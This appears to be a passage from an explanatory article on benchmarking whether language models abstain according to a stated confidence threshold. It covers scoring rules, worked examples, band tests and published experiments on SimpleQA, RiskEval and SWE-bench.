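An ideal reasoner would never show such a gap, because it would state and act on the same probability. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and are updated on each day's outcome, must be certain that it will be well calibrated in the long run. That certainty can be misplaced. In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane pointed out that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is also coherent. An ideal reasoner therefore needs probabilities that are coherent and also match how often events occur. It will then state *q* as its confidence and answer when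 *q* is above *t*, which makes it calibrated in both senses.

The distinction therefore matters only if a model's decisions can be inconsistent with its stated confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that they often are, although abstention experiments by Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the two are at least linked.

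## How would a benchmark measure it?

Behavioural calibration concerns every threshold, so a tester has to ask the same questions several times. In the OpenAI preprint, Kalai and his co-authors suggested comparing a model's accuracy and error rates across thresholds, but gave no further detail. Their experiments for the *Nature* article supply most of a protocol:

1. Collect questions with answers that a grader can check. Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA.
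2. Add the scoring rule to each question, and ask it separately at each threshold. They used 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.
3. Sort every response into correct, wrong or abstained, by the same standard at every threshold.
4. Work out the score, coverage and accuracy among answered questions at each threshold, and compare them.

The tester should also record what the model did with each question at all four thresholds, because totals can't show whether the questions it answered at a higher threshold were all among those it answered at a lower one.

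The questions need to vary in difficulty. A model that is more than 90% likely to be right on each question should answer every question at all four thresholds, so it would look just like a model that ignores the instruction.

Including a threshold of 0 gives the tester an ordinary accuracy score. It also shows what the model would have answered on questions it declines at higher thresholds, so the tester can check whether declining was sensible. The instruction at this threshold has to ask for a guess outright, so a model that still abstains has broken the rule. The preprint's version begins "Make your best guess even if you are unsure".

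With a closed rubric, a tester can collect one set of answers and apply any penalty afterwards, because the model never sees the penalty. Ravikumar did this with published SimpleQA results for eight models. OpenAI's o1-preview came first at a threshold of 0.5 but fifth at about 0.67. Rescoring can help a developer choose a model for a given penalty. But the answers stay the same, so rescoring can't show whether a model adapts to a stated threshold.

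### Two ways to state the scoring rule

The instruction can present the rule either as a penalty for errors or as a reward of *t* points for abstaining. At a threshold of 0.75, two steps turn the reward version into the penalty version:

| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining earns 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.75 from each | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Divide each by 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

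Neither step changes which choice has the higher expected score, so a model that follows the rule should make the same decisions under both. Kalai and colleagues chose the abstention reward for their main experiments because it is easier to understand.

Ravikumar extends this to any set of three scores in which a correct answer earns more than abstaining, and abstaining earns at least as much as a wrong answer. The threshold is then

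*t* = (abstention score − wrong score)/(correct score − wrong score).

Scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, for example, gives a threshold of 0.5. A tester needs to vary only the threshold, because every other choice of scores leads to the same decisions as some threshold.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions in four groups of 100, and a model's chance of being right is 95% in the first group, 80% in the second, 60% in the third and 20% in the fourth. The table compares the expected scores of three invented models that all have these chances. The ideal model follows the stated threshold, the second model always answers, and the cautious model answers only the two easiest groups, whatever the threshold.

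| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Ideal model | Always answers | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 255 | 255 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 170 | 110 | 150 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 100 | −180 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 50 | −1,050 | −50 |

At a threshold of 0.75, for instance, the ideal model answers the 200 easiest questions and gets 175 right and 25 wrong on average, so it scores 175 − 3 × 25 = 100. The cautious model gets the same score because its fixed answering pattern happens to suit that threshold, so a benchmark that used only 0.75 couldn't distinguish the two models.

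Zero is a useful baseline, since any program can score zero by abstaining every time. As Ravikumar points out, a model beats this baseline exactly when its accuracy on the questions it answers is above the threshold. The model that always answers is right 63.75% of the time, so it scores below zero at any threshold above 0.6375.

If the four scores are averaged into one, the ranking of models can change with the version of the scoring rule the tester uses. Suppose one model is ideal except at 0.9, where it also answers the 80% group, and another is ideal except at 0, where it declines the two hardest groups. With error penalties, the first falls 100 points short of the ideal total and the second 80. With abstention rewards, the first falls only 10 points short and the second still 80. The two versions are equivalent at any one threshold, but the penalty version divides each shortfall by 1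 − *t*, which gives mistakes at high thresholds more weight in the average. Reporting each threshold separately avoids the problem.

### The criteria of Wu and colleagues

Scores show how well a model does but don't directly show whether it follows the rule. Wu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, set four criteria for that:

- A single model adjusts to any threshold without retraining.
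- At a threshold of 0, it is at least as accurate as the same model trained only to give correct answers.
- The share of all questions that it gets wrong falls as the threshold rises, and ideally approaches zero as the threshold approaches 1.
- At each threshold, its accuracy among answered questions is above *t*, and its accuracy on the declined questions would have been below *t* if it had answered them.

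The second criterion stops a developer from making a model more cautious but less knowledgeable. However, it requires a comparison model, which an outside tester of a commercial system won't have. The fourth criterion is closest to the definition of behavioural calibration. Its second half uses the model's answers at a threshold of 0.

Applied to the 400 questions, the fourth criterion compares each threshold with the following figures.

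| Threshold | Ideal: answered | Ideal: declined | Always answers: answered | Cautious: answered | Cautious: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 20% | 63.75% | 87.5% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 40% | 63.75% | 87.5% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 53.3% | 63.75% | 87.5% | 40% |

The ideal model passes every time. The model that always answers also passes at 0.5, because its accuracy of 63.75% is above 50% and there are no declined questions to check. It ignores the instruction and answers 100 questions on which it has only a 20% chance of being right, but the easier questions raise its average enough to hide this.

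The cautious model passes at both 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.5 it should have answered the 60% group, but its accuracy on everything it declined would have been only 40%, because the 20% group lowers the average. Both models fail at 0.9, so a tester who tries enough thresholds will catch them. But passing at any one threshold is weak evidence that a model followed the rule there.

### Testing the bands between thresholds

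The definition of behavioural calibration implies a sharper test, although this is a derivation and not a published standard. Take two thresholds, *t*₁ and a higher one, *t*₂. A model that follows the rule answers at *t*₁ only if *q* > *t*₁, and declines at *t*₂ only if *q* ≤ *t*₂. Every question that it answers at the first threshold and declines at the second must therefore satisfy

*t*₁ < *q* ≤ *t*₂.

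The expected accuracy on these questions is the average of their *q* values, so it also lies between *t*₁ and *t*₂. The tester should use the answers given at *t*₁, since the model treated those as good enough for the first threshold and would have had to reassess them for the second.

| Highest threshold at which the model answers | Required accuracy | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–50% | 20% |
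| 0.5 | 50–75% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 75–90% | 80% |
| 0.9 | above 90% | 95% |

The model that always answers now fails clearly. All 400 of its questions fall in the last band, where it needs more than 90% accuracy and has 63.75%. The cautious model has 200 questions in that band, with 87.5% accuracy, and declined the other 200 even when told to guess.

The band test also detects a model that responds to the threshold but is overconfident. Suppose a model overestimates its chance of being right by 20 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%. At a threshold of 0.75, it answers the 60% group, which it should decline. It still passes Wu and colleagues' fourth criterion at that threshold, because its accuracy is 78.3% on the questions it answers and would have been 20% on those it declines. The band test detects the error because the 60% group falls between 0.75 and 0.9, where accuracy should be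 at least 75%.

Accuracy within a band is an average, so a model could pass the band test even if it had no idea which of the 400 questions are harder and treated each as having a 63.75% chance of success. It would answer everything at thresholds of 0 and 0.5 and decline everything at 0.75 and 0.9. All its questions would fall in the 50–75% band with an accuracy of 63.75%, so it would pass, like Dawid's forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every day. The model's scores would be 255, 110, 0 and 0, well below the ideal model's at the three higher thresholds. A benchmark therefore needs to report the scores alongside the band test, because the band test checks only whether a model switches at the right level of confidence, while the scores also reflect how well it can tell easy questions from hard ones.

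A model may decline some questions at a low threshold but answer them at a higher one, so these questions fit none of the bands. The tester should count these reversals separately, because leaving them out would make an erratic model look more consistent than it is.

### SNR-Gain

Wu and colleagues also use a single figure to summarise how much a model improves as the threshold rises. Their signal-to-noise ratio, SNR(*t*), is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly at threshold *t* divided by the share that it answers wrongly. To cover every threshold, they average each share over the range from 0 to 1 and then divide one average by the other. SNR-Gain compares this overall ratio with the ratio when the model always has to guess:

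SNR-Gain = log(overall SNR/SNR(0)).

In the worked example, the ideal model answers each group at every threshold below that group's *q*. Averaged over all thresholds, it gets 194.25 questions right and 60.75 wrong, a ratio of 3.20. At a threshold of 0, it gets 255 right and 145 wrong, a ratio of 1.76. Its SNR-Gain is therefore ln(3.20/1.76), or about 0.60. The other two models have an SNR-Gain of 0. The cautious model's ratio of 7 is much higher than the ideal model's, but it is the same at every threshold.

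SNR-Gain therefore shows whether a model responds to the threshold, but not whether it responds by the right amount. A model could answer everything at a threshold of 0 and only the easiest group at any higher threshold, even 0.01. Its overall ratio would be 95/5 = 19, giving an SNR-Gain of 2.38, four times that of the ideal model. Yet at a threshold of 0.5 it would score 90 points, compared with the ideal model's 170. It would also fail Wu and colleagues' fourth criterion at 0.5, because it would have got 53.3% of the declined questions right. A high SNR-Gain is a good sign only if the model also meets the other criteria.

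For their main results, Wu and colleagues had the model answer each question only once and give a confidence figure. A program then withheld the answer at every threshold above that figure. This takes less compute than asking each question at many thresholds, and it guarantees that a question answered at one threshold is also answered at every lower one. But it tests the model's confidence figures, and a model with good figures may still fail to follow a threshold in its instructions. The figures may also depend on the prompt. *I-CALM* (2026), which states rewards for abstaining in the prompt, reports that such incentives change the coverage and error rate at a given confidence cut-off.

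### Risk–coverage curves

Research on systems that can decline to answer has a standard way to compare them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, define risk as the error rate among answered questions, which is 1 minus the accuracy among answered questions. If a system ranks its answers by confidence, a tester can start with the most confident answer, add the others one by one, and plot the risk at each level of coverage. The ideal model's curve passes through these points:

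| Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|
| 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 21.7% |
| 100% | 36.25% |

The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and a smaller area is better. For the ideal model, the area is about 0.155. If it ranked its answers at random, the risk would be 36.25% at every level of coverage, so the area would be 0.3625.

Zhang and colleagues use the curve to compare systems more fairly when they answer different numbers of questions. In their example, one model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. They therefore compare risk at matched coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered.

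However, a risk–coverage curve doesn't show whether a model obeyed a threshold. The model that always answers has 100% coverage and 36.25% risk, and the cautious model has 50% coverage and 12.5% risk. Both points lie exactly on the ideal model's curve, as do the overconfident model's points at every threshold, because all these models rank the questions correctly and differ only in where they stop answering. The curve measures how well a model ranks its answers, but behavioural calibration also requires the model to stop where the threshold says it should. Testing a model at four stated thresholds gives at most four points on the curve, and only one if the model ignores the threshold.

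### How many questions does the test need?

Dividing questions into bands leaves fewer in each, which makes the accuracy estimates less precise. If a model's true accuracy is 60% in a band of 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, just small enough to show that the accuracy is between 50% and 75%. With 25 questions the margin is 19 points, and the test can hardly distinguish one band from the next. Wu and colleagues' main test set, BeyondAIME, has 100 mathematics problems, which would leave about 25 in each of four equal bands. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so even a band with a tenth of them would have a margin of less than 5 points.

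High thresholds also make the scores noisier. At 0.9, changing one correct answer to a wrong one lowers the score by 10 points. The ideal model's expected score at this threshold is 50, but with 100 answers, each 95% likely to be right, the standard deviation is about 22, so an unlucky run could score near zero. At 0.99, each error subtracts 99 points, so a few errors would largely determine the score.

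Asking each question more than once reduces sampling noise but costs more. Kalai and colleagues averaged two answers per question under each prompt, and testing four models cost $2,778.56, mostly for the models' reasoning. Repetition can't make up for having too few questions, though, because ten answers to each of 100 questions still show only how a model handles those 100.

Repeating each question is particularly useful for the band test. If a model is 95% sure of an answer but by chance abstains once at 0.75, a single run might place that question in the 50–75% band and raise the accuracy there. Asking five times at each threshold and using the majority result would make this less likely. The tester should choose the number of repetitions and the majority rule before seeing the results, because both affect which band each question falls into.

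Another approach replaces the bands with an abstention curve. Kumaran and colleagues fitted one using a confidence measure that they had calibrated on 1,000 other questions. With no stated threshold, GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was 77%, and the switch between abstaining and answering was spread over roughly 10 points on either side. A tester could fit the same curve at each stated threshold and check whether this halfway point moves with the threshold. This method uses every question to locate the switch, but the result can't be more reliable than the confidence measure.

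### Grading the responses

Grading errors matter more as the threshold rises. Ravikumar cites an estimate that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors. If the official answer to each of those questions were wrong, a model that was always right would appear 93.5% accurate. At a threshold of 0.95, where a wrong answer loses 19 points, that model would average about −0.3 points per question, which is worse than a program that always abstained. High thresholds therefore make sense only on tests with very few errors in their answer keys.

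When the grader is another language model, it can also mark wrong answers as correct. Kalai and colleagues note that this sometimes happens with long responses, even in mathematics. These errors reward bluffing and make the tested model's accuracy in each band look higher than it is.

Recognising an abstention can be just as hard. On SimpleQA, a grader decides from ordinary prose whether the model attempted the question. A response such as "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1958" could count as a wrong answer, a correct one or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues leave hedged answers to future work. Ravikumar proposes that models choose abstention as a distinct action, and warns that openly released models will be at a disadvantage unless the benchmark's prompt tells them how to abstain. A benchmark could tell the model that only a fixed phrase counts as abstaining, and grade any other response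 on the answer it contains. Ravikumar would also exclude safety refusals from the count, since they don't indicate how confident the model is.

In the preprint, Kalai and his co-authors suggest treating a response with any falsehood as an error, which creates a further problem when answers are long. A biography with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 36% chance of being entirely correct. At a threshold of 0.5, the model should therefore withhold the whole text, even though nearly all of it is probably right.

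Wu and colleagues instead apply their criteria to individual claims. The model gives a numerical confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, and GPT-5 judges whether each step is correct. A tester can then compare the accuracy of the steps the model asserts with that of the steps it marks as uncertain. This gets more information from a long answer, but the results depend on a second language model's judgement of every step. The steps are also not independent, as Wu and colleagues found that incorrect solutions often contain several errors.

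### Does the wording matter?

A model might become more cautious because of the phrase "Answer only if", whatever number follows it. The tester can check for this by changing only the number and keeping the rest of the sentence the same. Any fall in coverage from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9 must then come from the number or from chance. A fall from 0 to 0.5 could also come from the wording, because Kalai and colleagues use a different sentence at 0 to ask for a guess.

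A benchmark can also check whether a model makes the same decisions under both versions of the scoring rule, as it should if it follows the rule. In a small comparison, Kalai and colleagues report similar performance with error penalties. That is reassuring, but users could express the same threshold in many other ways.

### Adding thresholds to SWE-bench

In the preprint, Kalai and his co-authors proposed adding stated thresholds to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks based on reports of faults in real software. A model working as an agent, which can read files and run programs, writes a change to the code, called a patch, and the benchmark runs tests on the patched code.

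A version with thresholds would need a separate command for abstaining, because an empty patch could also mean that the agent crashed or ran out of time. The instructions would have to make clear that abstaining can be the best choice. The tester would run every task at each threshold, so four thresholds would cost about four times as much as one.

The tests would also need to be more reliable. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version that human engineers had checked. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had previously passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If that rate applied throughout, a group of patches measured as 90% correct would be only about 72% correct. An agent that correctly judged its patch unsound and abstained at a threshold of 0.9 could then score lower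 than one that submitted the same patch.

Software tasks also complicate the band test, which assumes that *q* stays the same at every threshold. An agent told that errors are heavily penalised might run more tests before submitting and so produce a better patch. That would be desirable, but the agent's chance of success on a task could then be low at one threshold and high at the next. A tester could reduce the problem by revealing the threshold only after the agent has written its patch and must decide whether to submit it.

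Published results for SWE-bench with stated thresholds are hard to find, although researchers have studied other kinds of abstention in software repair. *Abstain and Validate* (2025) proposes an abstention policy for automated repair. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the correct fix in advance, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Across five models, agents made unnecessary changes in 35–65% of cases.

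The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone. It did so in 60.5% of cases when given only the fault report, 36.5% when told to edit the code, and 47.5% when told to reproduce the fault, with no mention of abstention. When the prompt told it to reproduce the fault and then either fix it or abstain, the figure was 88.5%. With 200 tasks, the margin of error was about 7 points or less.

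Gloaguen and colleagues then tried 150 tasks in which an earlier patch had failed to fix the fault, so the agent needed to act. The prompt that offered abstention raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate of wrongly leaving the code alone from 77.3% to 93.6%. It had made the agent more passive whether or not the code needed work. In these experiments the agent abstains when it judges that there is nothing to fix, whereas a threshold version would ask it to judge its own patch. An agent in that version could also become more passive in general, and might submit fewer patches at higher thresholds without withholding the ones most likely to be wrong. A tester who measured only coverage would mistake this for success, so the withheld patches would also have to be checked.

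## Do current models change their answers when the stated threshold changes?

In published tests, some models abstain more as the stated threshold rises, while others behave much the same whatever the threshold. No model in these tests followed the threshold closely.

### Four large models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A short instruction after each question stated the threshold and the matching reward for abstaining. The models ran on their default settings.

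The models abstained more at higher thresholds in all cases but one. The table gives their scores under the error penalties equivalent to the thresholds (0, 1, 3 and 9), so a program that always abstained would score 0 in the last three columns. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reprints the figures for the two highest thresholds.

| | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
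|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At a threshold of 0.5, all four models scored better than they would have by never answering, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse. At 0.9, a model with coverage *k* and accuracy *a* among answered questions scores *k*(10*a* − 9). The best score was −1.01 and *k* is at most 1, so *a* was below 80% for every model, although the models were told to give only answers more than 90% likely to be right.

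Abstaining still raised the models' scores a lot. If each model had repeated its threshold-0 answers at a threshold of 0.9, and everything it didn't get right at threshold 0 counted as an error, Gemini 3 Pro would have scored about −1.9 and the other three between −4.0 and −4.4. Compared with those scores, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 avoided roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the loss, but Gemini 3 Pro avoided only a fifth.

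Gemini's scores would fit a model that hardly changed its answers when the threshold changed. If it had got 67.5% of the questions right and 24.2% wrong at each of the three higher thresholds, it would have scored 0.43, −0.05 and −1.50, very close to its actual scores. The other three models' scores fit this pattern less well, GPT-5's least of all, so those models probably did change their answers between 0.5 and 0.9.

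Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. But a model could also score badly if it judged its chances correctly and answered anyway, and the scores can't distinguish the two. All four companies have also released newer models since these were tested.

### RiskEval

Wang and colleagues tested for both failures in January 2026 with a test called RiskEval. They told each model the penalty for a wrong answer, let it answer or abstain, and recorded its verbalised confidence. The penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, corresponding to thresholds from 9% to 99%, which the model had to work out for itself.

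The ten models included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, and most were smaller or cheaper than those in the *Nature* study. They answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. As the penalty grew, the models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence also barely changed, which is appropriate because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

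Wang and colleagues then calculated how each model would have scored if it had acted on its own stated confidence. The table gives average scores for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, across penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled to the size of the penalty, and abstaining every time would again score 0.

| | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Actual score | Score if it had acted on its confidence |
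|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

GPT-5-nano is the clearest case of a model failing to act on its stated confidence. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, but only 19% of its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with the confidence it stated. Acting on its stated confidence would have removed nearly all of its losses.

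All ten models would have gained 0.31 to 0.69 points, but none would have scored above zero. Their stated confidence on this benchmark was far too high, with calibration errors of 47 to 85 percentage points, and they also didn't act on the doubts they did express.

Wang and colleagues also tried a more explicit prompt, which told the model to use its stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, but abstention stayed almost unchanged. They acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever internal signal guides its decisions. If so, the model could be following that signal consistently even when its decisions don't match its stated confidence.

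### Does confidence cause abstention?

Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They recorded the calibrated probability each model gave to its chosen option before the models had any way to abstain, so the decision to abstain couldn't have influenced this measure of confidence.

Next, they asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and told the models to be cautious without giving a confidence threshold. Gemma 3 27B abstained on 27% of the questions, Qwen 80B on 44%, GPT-4o on 57% and DeepSeek 671B on 82%. Gemma was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 38.6%, compared with 67.5% for Qwen and 74.2% for DeepSeek, so the same instruction led to very different levels of caution.

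All four models abstained more often when their confidence was lower, but some other feature of the questions might produce both. To test whether low confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering to change the confidence signal inside Gemma directly.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 confidently and 25 with much less confidence. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They could then add the difference to Gemma's activations to make it more confident, or subtract it to make it less confident.

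On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering. Steering its activations most strongly towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering them most strongly towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. The questions and instructions hadn't changed, so the altered activations must have caused the difference.

The pattern may partly encode a readiness to abstain, not confidence alone, because Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups by comparing the probability of Gemma's best answer with the probability of abstaining. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they measured the shift in confidence with the same comparison, and Gemma abstains exactly when abstaining is its most probable option, so part of the 67% follows from how they measured confidence.

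### Stated thresholds from 0 to 100%

In their last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues varied the stated threshold from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently, answer if the rating was above the threshold, and otherwise abstain by choosing option 5. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, though Gemma did so only after the researchers changed the prompt.

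To see how well the models matched their confidence to the threshold, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's decisions. The curve shows how far a 1-point rise in confidence moves the threshold at which the model switches from answering to abstaining. In an ideal model, that threshold would move by 1 point. It moved by only 0.66 points for Gemma, which gave its own confidence too little weight, and by 1.80 points for GPT-4o, which gave its own too much.

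The table shows what the fitted curves imply for a question on which the model is 80% confident. The last two columns are calculated from the published switching points and the steepness of each curve.

| | Effect of 1 point of confidence | Switches at a threshold of | Abstains at 50% | Abstains at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal model | 1.00 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% | 34% | 59% |
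| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% | 36% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% | 45% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% | 53% | 81% |

DeepSeek switches between answering and abstaining closest to the right point, but its curve is the most gradual. It would abstain about a third of the time when it should answer, and answer about two-fifths of the time when it should abstain. Gemma's curve is much steeper, but it switches 26 points too early.

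GPT-4o was too cautious when the threshold was low. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for each 10-point rise in the threshold.

Gemma's result also depended heavily on the prompt. With the wording used for the other three models, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. The figure of 0.66 comes from that prompt. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B, which had abstained only 4% of the time when the prompt urged caution. The experiment shows that some models can respond to a threshold,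 but it probably overstates how readily models in general do so.

### The number or the mention of abstaining?

In November 2026, Moon separated the effect of mentioning abstention from the effect of the stated threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), saved at three stages of training. Moon gave them 500 trivia questions with Kalai and colleagues' rule, then repeated the test with one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

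| | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. A tester who compared only the first and last columns might conclude from the large rise in abstention that the models were following the threshold.

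Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested eight other models, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and four of them abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the extra line. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased those rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Decisions on individual questions were inconsistent too. Moon tested the rule without the extra line at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. On average, the 12 versions abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one on 13.5% of questions, and OLMo 3 did so on up to 40.1%. Random sampling can't explain this, because the models always chose the most probable next word. A different number in the prompt might still change a close decision, or change how confident the model is.

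Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than changing the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, abstention averaged 10% when the prompt told models to answer only if they were more than 75% sure and otherwise abstain, and 35% when it told them to reply "I don't know" below 75%. Among these alternative wordings, abstention was highest, at 55%, when the prompt gave no threshold and told models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. All the prompts that supplied the phrase "I don't know" produced more abstention than those that only mentioned abstaining.

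Some of these percentages depend on what counts as an abstention. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly all the abstentions under the original rule were replies that didn't open by declining to answer, so a grading model had to infer them from the text. A simpler rule, which looked only for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence, found almost no abstentions for these models. Under either rule, all 12 versions scored below zero at the 0.75 threshold.

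### Could the models have been right to abstain?

A model that abstains on nearly every question at every threshold might still be following the rule, if its confidence in nearly all its answers is below 50%. With the extra line, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5. When forced to answer those questions, it got 32% right, so confidence below 50% would have been roughly correct on average.

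But the models could distinguish some of their correct answers from their wrong ones. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct and adjusted the probability it gave to "true" using the known results. A program then gave the answer only when the adjusted probability was above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. The models with the extra line answered 7%. The program scored higher for all 12 versions.

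This advantage was clear only at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.75, the difference in scores was too small to be conclusive, and the adjustment didn't always work on new questions. When Moon made the adjustment using TriviaQA questions and applied it to PopQA questions, the program scored worse at 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining. The models had useful information about their own accuracy, but using it to decide reliably when to answer required similar questions with known answers.

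Moon also tested whether the models could apply a threshold without estimating anything. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On Moon's measure, a model that followed the rule perfectly would score 1 and a model that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. Some of them gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so the test didn't fully remove the need for judgement.

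When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.51. Two larger models did well even when shown a real answer, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when these two models made the ordinary decision of whether to give their own answers or abstain, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention by only about 3 points, so being able to compare two numbers evidently isn't enough to make a model follow a stated threshold.

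*Answer, refuse, or guess?*, a 2025 study by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues (a different group from the ByteDance researchers), had found something similar in larger models. It tested prompts that told models the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. According to Moon's summary, leading models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, but still didn't make the choices that would maximise their score. They chose better when they were given the decision on its own, or when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected reward.

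### Rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors

*I-CALM* compared two ways of encouraging caution, rewarding abstention and penalising errors. According to Moon, it found that models responded far more to the reward.

A model that followed the rule would respond only to the threshold that the reward for abstaining and the penalty for a wrong answer create together. Offering half a point for abstaining, with no penalty, gives the same threshold of 0.5 as a penalty of 1 point with no reward. A model that abstains more under the first scheme than the second is reacting to how the prompt presents the incentive.

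This seems to conflict with Moon's results, because Kalai and colleagues' rule offers a reward for abstaining, and increasing that reward from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect. Moon suggests that both findings could be true if models respond to whether the prompt offers a reward but not to its size. *I-CALM* also reports that coverage collapsed for one small model, Llama-3-8B, when the prompt contained an explicit "I don't know" instruction, which is consistent with the effect of Moon's extra line.

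### Why do the results conflict?

The four main experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Models | What the prompt stated | Effect of a higher threshold or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four large reasoning models | Threshold and reward for abstaining | More abstention in all cases but one |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten models, mostly smaller | Penalty for errors | Almost none |
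| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and three open models | Threshold, with a numbered option for abstaining | More abstention, but at the wrong thresholds |
| Moon | Open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters | Threshold and reward, with or without the extra line | Little change, or slightly less abstention |

Question difficulty doesn't explain the differences. Humanity's Last Exam was so hard for the models in RiskEval that they should have abstained on most of it at high penalties, but they kept answering. Moon's four final models got between 35% and 61% of the main trivia questions right when forced to answer. On a sample of 200 much harder questions from SimpleQA Verified, where they got 6–11% right without a scoring rule, none of the four abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75.

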